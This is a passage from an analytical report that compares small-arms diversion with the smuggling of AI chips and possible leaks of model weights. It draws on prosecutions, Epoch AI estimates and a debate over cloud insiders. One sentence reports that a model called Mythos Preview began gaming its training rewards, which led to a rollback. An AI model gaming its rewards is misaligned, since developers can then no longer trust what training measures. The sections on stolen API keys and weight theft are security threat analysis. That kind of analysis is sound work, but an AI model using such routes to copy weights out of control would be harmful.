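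The Small Arms Survey reports that on 4 November 2000 an Ilyushin-18 left Moldova for the United Arab Emirates, supposedly to collect passengers whose own aircraft had broken down. According to the plane's operator, the crew learned on arrival that the other aircraft was working again. A representative of Centrafrican Airlines, which Bout reportedly owned, then offered them a job carrying cargo to Uganda and on to Liberia. The contract described the load as "Technical Equipment".

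The plane picked up seven tons of sealed boxes at Entebbe, containing 1,000 of the 2,250 guns that the Ugandan government believed were going back to Slovakia. It reached Monrovia, the Liberian capital, on 22 November. By the time the crew returned three days later for the other 1,250, Ugandan officials had learned of the broker's side deal. They had also noticed that the declared destination was Guinea but the flight plan pointed to Liberia. They impounded the plane.

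End-use inspections, in which an exporting state checks that the buyer still has the weapons, would not have prevented this diversion. An inspector looks for weapons that are missing without explanation, and Uganda could honestly have explained that its army had rejected these guns and sent them back. A duty to notify Slovakia of any retransfer would have made little difference either, because the Ugandans did not think they were making one. The useful check would have been on the return journey, for instance asking the Slovak factory whether it expected a delivery. The same weakness probably affects repairs and the disposal of surplus, because the owner expects the item to leave in those cases too.

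The Ugandan guns count as misuse too, because the army had entrusted them to al-Masri.

### Leaks that need no sale

Weapons can also leave official hands without an export or a forged certificate, usually because someone in the armed forces or police sells them. *Under the Radar* (Picard and Goodman, 2025), a study for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, collected more than 400 cases of diversion involving alleged or proven corruption in 70 countries, mostly from 2017 to 2024. More than 350 involved officials who stole or embezzled state weapons for private gain.

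Only 17 cases arose in production and 61 in international transfers. The largest group arose while weapons were in use or storage, although Picard and Goodman give its size as 283 in one place and 318 in another. In at least 45 cases, soldiers or police officers were accused of selling their issued weapons for things such as cash, livestock or alcohol. Middle-ranking and senior officials took part in at least 53 cases, often involving larger quantities. Prosecutors in Colombia say a network of soldiers sold more than 150,000 rounds of ammunition and 2,000 grenades to a guerrilla faction between 2019 and 2021, for over $450,000.

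Corrupt officials can hide illegal sales by making an armoury harder to audit. After a fire or an explosion, for example, nobody can count what was there. A former deputy defence minister of Kazakhstan alleged that officers kept depots in poor condition to conceal illegal sales of surplus ammunition.

Officials can sell permission as well as weapons. Kenya disbanded its firearms licensing board in 2019 after allegations that the board's chief had taken bribes, and officials estimated that 4,000 of the country's 15,000 licences were fraudulent. In Paraguay, the authorities arrested senior officials, mostly from the agency that handles arms imports, for allegedly taking bribes from an importing company. Over three years the company and its network allegedly brought in 43,000 weapons, many for criminal groups. The company's head says he is innocent. If such allegations are true, a gun may be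 authorised on paper when it arrives even though it is destined for a gang.

The dataset helps explain how insiders take weapons, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all leaks insiders cause. Insiders dominate the sample because Picard and Goodman generally excluded battlefield capture, looting, theft by outsiders and supply that a government arranged for national security reasons.

Some leakage involves no sale. UNIDIR's *Diversion Analysis Framework* (Malaret Baldo et al., 2021), built from over 200 cases, lists negligence, desertion and abandonment as ways forces lose weapons. It also lists rental, which a stock check could easily miss because an officer who hires out a rifle for one night may have it back before the next count. Guns awaiting destruction are also vulnerable to diversion, since their owner has no further use for them. Holtom and Jongleux report that corrupt police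 officers and gun dealers in South Africa passed such guns to criminals in the Western Cape.

Capturing weapons requires neither documents nor an accomplice. Malaret Baldo and colleagues found that Boko Haram, the jihadist group based in north-eastern Nigeria, obtained weapons from the stocks of Niger and Nigeria mainly by attacking security positions. It also bought some, including newly acquired Chinese rifles that a senior security officer in Niger's Diffa region stole in 2013. He chiselled off the serial numbers before selling them to the group, and recruited three officers from other forces to supply more. Better vetting might have stopped that officer, but it would not have protected an outpost under attack.

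### Conditions that produce the pattern

Five conditions help to explain why guns leak as they do. One is that lawful factories make most of the stock.

Guns also last for decades, so the period after delivery is much longer than the journey. If a rifle spends one month in shipment and 30 years in an armoury, the monthly risk of diversion would have to be 360 times higher during shipment for the two periods to produce equal losses.

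The third condition is that guns are spread across many different holders, many of whom keep poor records. Serious weaknesses in managing, recording or disposing of stocks played an important role in at least 50 of Picard and Goodman's cases. Rich armies also lose track of weapons. The United States bought 370,251 small arms for Iraqi security forces after the 2003 invasion and failed to log most of the serial numbers properly. US auditors later found that the Defense Department could not fully account for at least 190,000 weapons, the Small Arms Survey reported. But a gap in the records does not prove diversion, and Turkish officials had recovered only dozens of the pistols issued to Iraqi forces.

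Unauthorised buyers also pay more. The FARC paid $8 million for its rifles, according to The Texas Observer (2004). If that sum covered only the 10,000 rifles delivered, each cost $800, more than eight times what Jordan's customers paid. If it covered all 50,000, each cost $160. The markup, which has to cover bribes and transport as well as profit, would be about $7 million in the first case and $3.3 million in the second.

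The premium also helps explain why elaborate paperwork goes with large shipments. A $50,000 certificate adds $50 to the cost of each gun in a lot of 1,000 but $5,000 in a lot of ten, so someone moving ten guns would do better to hide them in a car.

Finally, some states supply unauthorised groups themselves or help others to do it. Officials can provide real certificates, take custody of a cargo at the port and arrange its onward journey. Private traffickers find these things difficult. In 1992 Polish officials rejected the crude forgeries that the arms broker Monzer al-Kassar first offered for weapons meant for Somalia. According to UN investigators, he then recruited the Latvian armed forces' head of procurement, who signed for the shipment in return for 300 rifles and 250,000 rounds of ammunition.

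State supply can also lead to further leaks, because secret programmes avoid the usual controls. The United States covertly gave Afghan rebels an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Stinger missiles between 1986 and 1988. Independent observers thought that about 600 were still missing in 1996, even though the CIA had offered $100,000 or more for each one returned.

### Five predictions for AI

If AI chips and model weights leak under similar conditions to weapons, recorded leaks should show the five patterns below. Some of those conditions may not apply, particularly to model weights, which people can copy, so each prediction comes with an observation that would count against it.

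1. Leaked items were first lawfully made and held. Large numbers of leading accelerators from factories that had no permission to make them would count against this. As with the wide prediction (M + T > U), so little could contradict it that its success would add little support to the comparison with guns. That is especially true of weights, since developers generally need no permit to train a model.

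2. Custody breaks after the item leaves its maker. For guns, this follows from long service lives and the large number of holders. The prediction fails if most missing chips disappear from the manufacturer's own premises, or if most leaked weights come from the developer's own computers. The risk of failure is greater for weights, because a developer may never send an unpublished model to anyone else.

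3. False paperwork and intermediaries matter more than force. This describes diverted gun exports better than it describes stocks in a war zone, where attackers simply take what they find. For AI, force would include robbing a warehouse and breaking into a computer network. If robbers and intruders obtain more than front companies and dishonest brokers do, the prediction is wrong. It would also be wrong if most leaks came from employees who copied files they could already open, because they need neither forged papers nor a middleman. Those employees would still support the separate claim that authorised parties let out more than outsiders take (M > T).

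4. The largest lots involve a state or a large organisation. "Involve" has to mean knowing participation, because large companies make and buy most AI chips and are therefore present in almost any big case. The Nicaraguan rifles are a partial counter-example from small arms, since private brokers arranged the deal by deceiving the government that sold them. The prediction fails for AI if the biggest lots turn out to be the work of small brokers who fooled every large organisation in the chain, or if they consist of many small purchases by unconnected people. For weights, the capability of the model is a better measure of size than the number of files.

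5. Poor accounting hides losses. The evidence to look for is who discovers a leak, and how soon. If customs officers, journalists or strangers on the internet find items before the owner has missed them, the prediction gains support. It loses support if owners detect most losses promptly from their own records, or if independent audits can match nearly every item to its entry. An absence of reported losses is not evidence for either view, because a company with excellent controls and a company with no inventory would both have nothing to report.

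## How AI chips leave authorised channels, and how many

Most public knowledge of chip smuggling comes from a few criminal cases and from journalists who talked to sellers in China, even though AI servers are new, expensive and labelled with serial numbers, which should make them easier to trace than old rifles. The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom they called a broker and "fixer".

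### One server's route to China

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the allegations. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a South-east Asian company ("Company-1" in the court papers) to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States. It shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China without the licence US law requires.

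*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the defendants allegedly got past the Supermicro compliance team whose job was to stop such diversion.

| Step | Check | How the defendants allegedly got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips go to Supermicro | Supermicro is a lawful customer | There was nothing to get past, because this sale was legal |
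| Company-1 orders servers | Supermicro reviews who will use them | False records named Company-1 as the end user |
| Supermicro ships the servers | Compliance staff can put orders on hold | Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds removed |
| Company-1 takes delivery | Supermicro audits the buyer | A "friendly" auditor, false leases for data-centre space and dummy servers |
| Brokers send the servers to China | A US re-export licence | Nobody obtained one, and unmarked boxes hid the contents |
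| The US government checks afterwards | Inspection by the Commerce Department | Dummy servers and false statements to an officer |

The dummies were non-working copies of Supermicro's servers, and the defendants allegedly set out thousands of them. Some were in a rented warehouse during a company audit in August 2025 and again during the Commerce Department's inspection that December. Before the inspection, the warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then moved onto the dummies and their boxes.

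According to the indictment, Company-1 could not have stored or used the quantities it was ordering, which is why it needed false leases. The Ivorian army similarly ordered cartridges that none of its listed rifles could fire. In both cases, someone could have spotted the mismatch before the goods shipped by comparing the order with what the buyer could use.

Chips are hardest to trace inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so resellers can look for customers fairly openly. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, cites Financial Times reporting that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months in 2025. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's products, but Epoch AI could not tell how many of those servers had come through Company-1 and how many through smaller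 smugglers.

### What the Supermicro case has established

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, and news reports usually describe all of them as diverted. The Department of Justice gives a firm figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth went to China. The indictment also says that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. If that is right, the diverted total is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

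Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice. The plea establishes his guilt and makes the general outline of the scheme much harder to dispute, but it doesn't prove the charges against the other two men or establish the number of servers.

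As of December 2026, Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported that Liaw's trial was delayed from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company, which might affect his defence.

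Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the people involved had deceived the company, and in August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The indictment is consistent with part of this, since it describes others at the company working to mislead its compliance team.

The case counts as misuse by an authorised holder, because Supermicro sold the servers to Company-1, which passed them on. Prosecutors allege that senior people at Supermicro knew where the servers were going and helped to send them. If that is true, the case belongs in this category even for a reader who regards a front company's lies as a kind of theft.

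### A staged audit in Taiwan

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, described a similar failure on August 24, 2026, this time involving a distributor. They charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang (not the Supermicro defendant of the same name), according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The Taipei Times (2026) reports that eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and that the ninth is accused in a related case of siphoning money from a distributor.

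The defendants worked at almost every point along the supply chain. Focus Taiwan (2026) lists the Nvidia manager, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch, the chief executive of the distributor Albatron, a project manager at a data-centre company and a head of customs clearance.

Company rules required staff to visit any customer that wanted more than eight high-end servers. Prosecutors say Chang and a Supermicro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data centre and hid the fact that Flying Tiger, the supposed end user, had never leased enough space for the equipment (The Next Web, 2026). They say Chang then reported the inspection as complete, and Supermicro approved the sale of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips.

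Of these, 74 reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong with the help of a company some defendants had set up in Japan. The attempt to send the other 56 failed, and they are still in Taiwan. Supermicro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

The Next Web also reported that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million each, close to double the US price. At that price, the 74 servers would have sold for roughly $35 million more than they cost, before transport and bribes. The FARC may have paid more than eight times the normal price for its rifles, so the premium on servers is proportionally smaller. But it comes to about half a million dollars per server, which would pay for far more deception than the extra $700 or so on a rifle.

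### Lui, Megaspeed and smaller cases

Not every alleged scheme needed help from inside a manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest on October 1, 2026 of the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) identifies him as Greg Lui and his company as EarthMade Computer. According to the indictment, he and others bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with papers naming permissible users, and re-exported them to China.

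EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally earn their money by carrying customers' goods, so a bank or supplier might have asked why two of them were paying for servers. The three charges against Lui remain allegations.

It is unclear whether anyone smuggled anything in the Megaspeed case. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud computing company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, most of which seem to have been from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100.

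As with the weapons US auditors could not trace in Iraq, the gap may have innocent causes, such as equipment in storage, in transit or at an uncounted site. The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker than that on Supermicro because it comes from journalism rather than an indictment. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

US prosecutors have also brought smaller cases. In one, three people allegedly sought chips from a Californian hardware company and planned to send them through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. In Florida, four US residents are charged with conspiring to export Nvidia chips, according to the department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

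Admissions cover far fewer chips than allegations do. Only one entry in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips is marked as resting on a plea deal. It covers 1,776 H100 chips linked to a company called Hao Global, less than 1 per cent of the chips listed. Epoch AI compiled the list before Sun's plea, which lends some support to a much larger entry.

### Estimating the total

Known cases can't give a total, because some smugglers are never caught. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

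In the central estimate, smuggled chips account for about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more of China's computing power than legal imports and domestic production together. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not Chinese customers' remote use of chips abroad, which is often legal.

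Epoch AI based its figure on two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. One starts with reports of chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, and the other with reports of chips on sale in China. Because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, the two methods would give the same number if both were perfect.

#### The diversion estimate

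The first estimate begins with a table of alleged diversions that adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and for chips that might not have arrived. It then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had detected. In simplified form,

total smuggled = chips in known cases that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

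Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If known cases account for 10 per cent of the chips diverted there, the total is 1.5 million. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 80 per cent it is about 190,000. Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from this detection rate.

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text has 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25 per cent, while a footnote has 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 per cent. The discrepancy hardly affects the middle or top of the resulting estimate, but in the example above, using 60 per cent instead of 80 raises the bottom from 190,000 to 250,000.

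There is also little direct evidence for either range. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argued that these are better guides than rates for drug smuggling, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can go back through the accounts and find earlier shipments. The Supermicro case, where one indictment covered two years of purchases, fits that argument. But nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught about as often as tax evaders.

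The Lui case shows how long detection can take. Lui allegedly sent his servers in 2023 and 2024, but Epoch AI's April 2026 table names neither him nor EarthMade. One of his orders was for 27 servers for about $7.6 million in total, or $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers, which would hold around 8,500 chips if each had eight, a common design. Only three entries in the table are larger.

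#### The resale estimate

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Most of the evidence comes from journalists. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found a similar number and spoke to 11. Some sellers had a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000.

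For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers sold 1,500 chips each, they would have sold 112,500. Epoch AI also assumed that sellers handle only about 82 per cent of the chips, because some buyers arrange their own smuggling instead of using the open market. Dividing 112,500 by 0.82 gives a total of about 137,000 chips. The model's own average is higher than this mid-range example because a few very large sellers can raise the total a lot.

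Sellers also face the same market, and a new export ban can raise everyone's sales at once. If a model let each seller's figures vary independently, high and low figures would tend to cancel out and the total would look more certain than it is. Epoch AI therefore applied a shared random shock to all sellers as well as individual variation. It also allowed for bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips were smuggled in that period.

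#### Combining the two

Epoch AI used Monte Carlo simulation for these calculations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from its assumed range, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the interval is the range that contains the central 90 per cent of results.

The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI took a weighted average of draws from the two, with more weight on diversion, to get the median of 660,000.

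Averaging the two estimates also narrowed the interval, which is open to question. When one simulation gives a very high number, the other usually gives a more ordinary one, so the average is less extreme than the high one. That is reasonable if the two estimates have separate sources of error, but these are only partly separate. Five of the sellers and brokers in the diversion table also appear in the resale table, and both methods depend on reporters finding people willing to talk. The true range of uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

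#### Other estimates

Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated smuggling for 2024 alone. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI put the three side by side:

| | CNAS, 2024 only | ChinaTalk, through 2025 | Epoch AI, through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
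| Chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's own figures for 2024 are 169,000 chips and 159,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's total through 2025 is about 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 per cent higher in computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were of the Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch AI's assumption seems better, since the Supermicro indictment mentions Blackwell chips and the Financial Times found them widely available in China.

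The three estimates roughly agree, but that adds less confidence than it would if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its resale estimate on the CNAS method. If journalists misjudged the number of Chinese sellers in 2024, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Two cases make up most of the record

Two entries in Epoch AI's diversion table, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up 89 per cent of the total of 282,000. The next largest entry is about 10,000. Measured by number of chips instead of computing power, the two account for 130,000 of about 157,000, or 83 per cent.

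This concentration depends partly on Megaspeed, whose missing chips may not have been smuggled. Without them, the table's total would fall to 171,000 H100-equivalents, but known diversion would still be highly concentrated, with Supermicro alone accounting for 82 per cent.

Undetected smuggling may be less concentrated in large schemes. Prosecutors and reporters are more likely to notice a billion-dollar scheme than a seller with 20 chips, and interviews in China suggest many sellers were small. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, of which about 408,000 fall outside the two big cases. If small operations moved all of those, the two cases would account for at most 38 per cent of the total.

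The concentration also makes the diversion estimate less stable. If investigators had missed the Supermicro case, the table would contain half as much, and the same detection rate would give roughly half the estimate. An estimate based on hundreds of medium-sized cases would depend less on whether investigators found any one of them.

Concentration does, however, make enforcement easier. If most smuggled chips pass through a few very large buyers, a small number of thorough checks could noticeably reduce smuggling. A government trying to stop guns leaking from homes, by contrast, may have to deal with millions of owners.

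### What the record leaves out

All of these cases involve people who bought chips, sold them or arranged their delivery. That doesn't show that theft is unimportant, because Epoch AI looked for allegations that chips had been redirected to China. Servers stolen from a Texas warehouse and sold to an American buyer would not appear in its table. Conflict Armament Research's dataset has a similar gap for home-made guns.

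A fair comparison would need police reports, insurance claims and carriers' records of stolen cargo, with AI accelerators listed separately from laptops and gaming cards. These records might well show more thefts than smuggling schemes, because a theft can be as small as one pallet, but probably fewer chips stolen than smuggled. The alleged diversions in Epoch AI's table involve about 157,000 chips, and Supermicro's servers cost roughly $31,000 per chip, so thieves would have had to take nearly $5 billion of equipment to match them. Owners would notice losses on that scale and claim for them, and insurers would raise their prices. The narrower prediction, that authorised parties let out more than outsiders take (M > T), is therefore probably right for chips, although nobody has measured it.

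How front companies are classified affects the split between misuse and theft more than missing theft data does. Company-1 and EarthMade count here as authorised holders. If buying under false pretences counted as theft instead, Supermicro's 141,000 H100-equivalents would still count as misuse, because its own managers were allegedly involved. At the most extreme, every other entry would move to theft, leaving about 141,000 on each side.

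### The five predictions

The small-arms evidence led to five predictions about how chips would leak. The first was that leaked items would have been lawfully made and held. This is true in every case described here but, as expected, adds little.

The second was that items are diverted after they leave their maker. This happened with Supermicro's servers, which left authorised channels after Company-1 had received them, and with the servers that EarthMade allegedly bought and re-exported. But rifles leak after delivery because they spend decades in many armouries, whereas the smuggled servers leaked soon after purchase because the buyers never meant to keep them. In Supermicro's case, people inside the manufacturer allegedly planned the diversion before the order existed. A government that copied small-arms policy and concentrated on old stock would miss diversions like these. Old chips may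 become a problem later, as data centres replace them, but they will also be worth less.

False paperwork and middlemen mattered more than force, in line with the third prediction. The known schemes relied on false end-user statements, leases, websites and inspection reports. Epoch AI noted that all the diversion cases known so far went through middlemen. Its table could not have included most robberies, so this supports the importance of middlemen within smuggling but is only weak evidence that they matter more than force.

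The fourth prediction, that a state or large organisation knowingly takes part in diverting the largest lots, is the hardest to judge. Supermicro is a large company, and a board member is among the defendants. But the scheme was meant to fool its compliance staff, among others, and the company says it was a victim. In the charges described here, prosecutors do not accuse any government of arranging the shipments. If a court convicts Liaw, the case will support a modified prediction, that diverting large lots requires senior people inside a large organisation. If it acquits him, it will remain possible that a manager in Taiwan, a contractor and some brokers deceived everyone above them.

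The prediction about poor accounting was partly wrong. Supermicro's compliance team noticed something odd about Company-1's orders and put shipments on hold. In the Taiwan case, the required inspection took place and the report was filed. The records existed, but insiders falsified them. Megaspeed fits the prediction a little better, because outsiders published the gap, but they could do so only because import records and Nvidia's catalogue were precise enough to compare, and most armouries in conflict zones have nothing that precise.

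### Inspections and location checks

Inspections have a poor record in these cases, mainly because the inspectors looked at things that were easy to fake. The right sticker on a box doesn't prove what is inside. In Taiwan the inspectors saw a real data centre, but apparently nobody confirmed with its owner how much of it the customer had leased.

The Commerce Department's inspection in December 2025 was less clearly a failure. According to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the officer, but prosecutors brought charges about three months later and had the warehouse's surveillance footage. Either the inspection misled the government only briefly, or investigators already suspected the buyer.

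Inspectors could ask for evidence that is harder to forge. They could switch on a random sample of servers and have the chips run a calculation, which a dummy server cannot do. They could also check electricity use. Supermicro's alleged diversions involved about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 servers at eight chips each. A busy server of this type draws around 10 kilowatts or more, so the whole order would need at least 100 megawatts, before cooling. A buyer who claims to be running that many servers should have a very large electricity bill, which the power company could confirm.

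Location verification would put the question to the chip itself. In the usual design, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

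A reply that reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away, which could be in a Malaysian data centre but not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a fast reply is proof that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network congestion also causes delays.

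The method has trouble with chips that do not reply. Company-1 supposedly kept its servers in a warehouse, and a server still in its box cannot reply even if it has not been smuggled. A location rule would therefore need a deadline for switching on and checking every chip, and a penalty for buyers who miss it. Smugglers might also try to extract the secret key from the hardware or disable the feature, which would be difficult but could pay well at half a million dollars per server. These arguments are based on how the technique works and do not show how it would perform against smugglers who had prepared for it.

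The best evidence that any control has worked comes from Taiwan, where 56 of the 130 servers never left. They would have sold for about $56 million in China if nobody had intervened. Smuggling may also have slowed since 2025. Epoch AI suggested that the disruption of several large operations might reduce the flow, but noted that changes in export rules also affect the incentive to smuggle. A fall in new cases would not show whether fewer chips are leaking or smugglers have become harder to catch.

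## Who holds copies of model weights and fine-tuned checkpoints

Supermicro had to ship its servers to sell them, and whoever took delivery could send them on. The developer of a closed model can sell access to it while keeping the weights private. Customers send queries over the internet to servers that run the model, and they receive only the answers. As a result, few organisations hold the weights of a leading closed model, even though many can use it.

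### Who has the file

During training, the weights are in the memory of the training cluster, a large group of connected chips, and the developer regularly saves checkpoints to storage. It keeps old checkpoints in case it has to return to one. In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint after a model called Mythos Preview began to game its training rewards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A checkpoint from late in training may be almost as capable as the finished model, so old checkpoints need guarding too.

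The developer then copies the finished weights to inference servers, which must hold them in memory to run the model for users. Eight Nvidia H200 chips together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, barely enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A popular model needs many servers, so many copies of its weights are in use at once.

Some model weights are stored on servers that belong to other companies. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* listed four places where customers could reach its main models: its own service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. When a cloud company's machines run a model, they hold a copy of its weights. But a cloud company can also resell access to a model that the developer runs elsewhere, so a listing in its catalogue does not prove that it has the weights.

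Government versions can run on separate networks. Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained further for national security work, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need at least a Secret clearance, and as of February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how they used it. Users send queries to the model, and the weights stay on machines in those clouds.

An on-premises installation puts the weights file in a building that the developer does not control. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on hardware that sits in a customer's own data centre and can run without an internet connection. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

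### Who can only send queries

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, usually work through an API, which lets their software send queries to the developer's servers. In August 2026 Anthropic asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sealed test environment whose only outside connection, by default, is to the model's API.

An evaluator that works this way has an API key, a secret code that identifies an approved user. A thief who steals the key can use the model but doesn't get its weights, and the developer can cancel the key, which it can't do with stolen weights. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and ran up a large bill on public models. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a software flaw to get a key for Mythos Preview, which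 was not on general release. They could query it for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's report. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody reached the weights.

Early-access customers are usually in the same position as evaluators. Anthropic lets invited organisations use Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, through a programme for securing important software. The general public gets Fable 5, which has the same weights but more classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. The filters that make the public version safer are not in the weights file, so someone who stole the file could run the model without them. Even the most trusted customer, by contrast, gets only the access Anthropic chooses to give.

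| Party | Does it have the file? | What it can normally do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training cluster | Yes, along with older checkpoints | Train and save the model |
| Developer's inference servers | Yes, in many copies | Run the model |
| Cloud company that runs the model | Yes, on its machines | Run it on the developer's terms |
| Classified cloud or on-premises site | Yes, on the machines there | Run it for local users, who send queries |
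| Outside evaluator | Usually not | Send queries, sometimes with fewer safeguards |
| Early-access customer | Usually not | Send queries, sometimes with fewer safeguards |
| Ordinary customer | No | Send queries, with safeguards |

People in the last three rows can misuse a model but cannot pass on its weights, because they don't have them. They can train a competing model on its answers, which is called distillation, but this produces an imitation of the model, not a copy of its weights.

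### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

The cloud company is the hardest entry in the table to assess, because its staff may not be able to copy a file stored on its machines. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own security commitments on this point. Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but not against "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

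Habryka worried that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could send a team to the machines that hold Claude's weights. He considered this corporate espionage, which the policy covered. He also said that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Jason Clinton, who worked on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere, but he would not discuss particular partners.

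Another Anthropic employee took "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and thought the scenario was outside the policy's scope. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, instead of the 50 to 100 he had expected. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, and guessed that someone who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights.

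They disagreed less about how likely such a theft was. Habryka estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The employee did not think executives would approve one with AI at its current level. Neither could settle the technical question in public, because that would have required details of how Anthropic and its partners protect the file.

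The answer also affects whether a leak would count as theft or misuse. A technician who copied the weights without permission to open the file would be committing theft, even if they had access to the machine. If an executive at the cloud company ordered the copy, it would be misuse, because the company had permission to hold the weights.

### Full checkpoints and adapters

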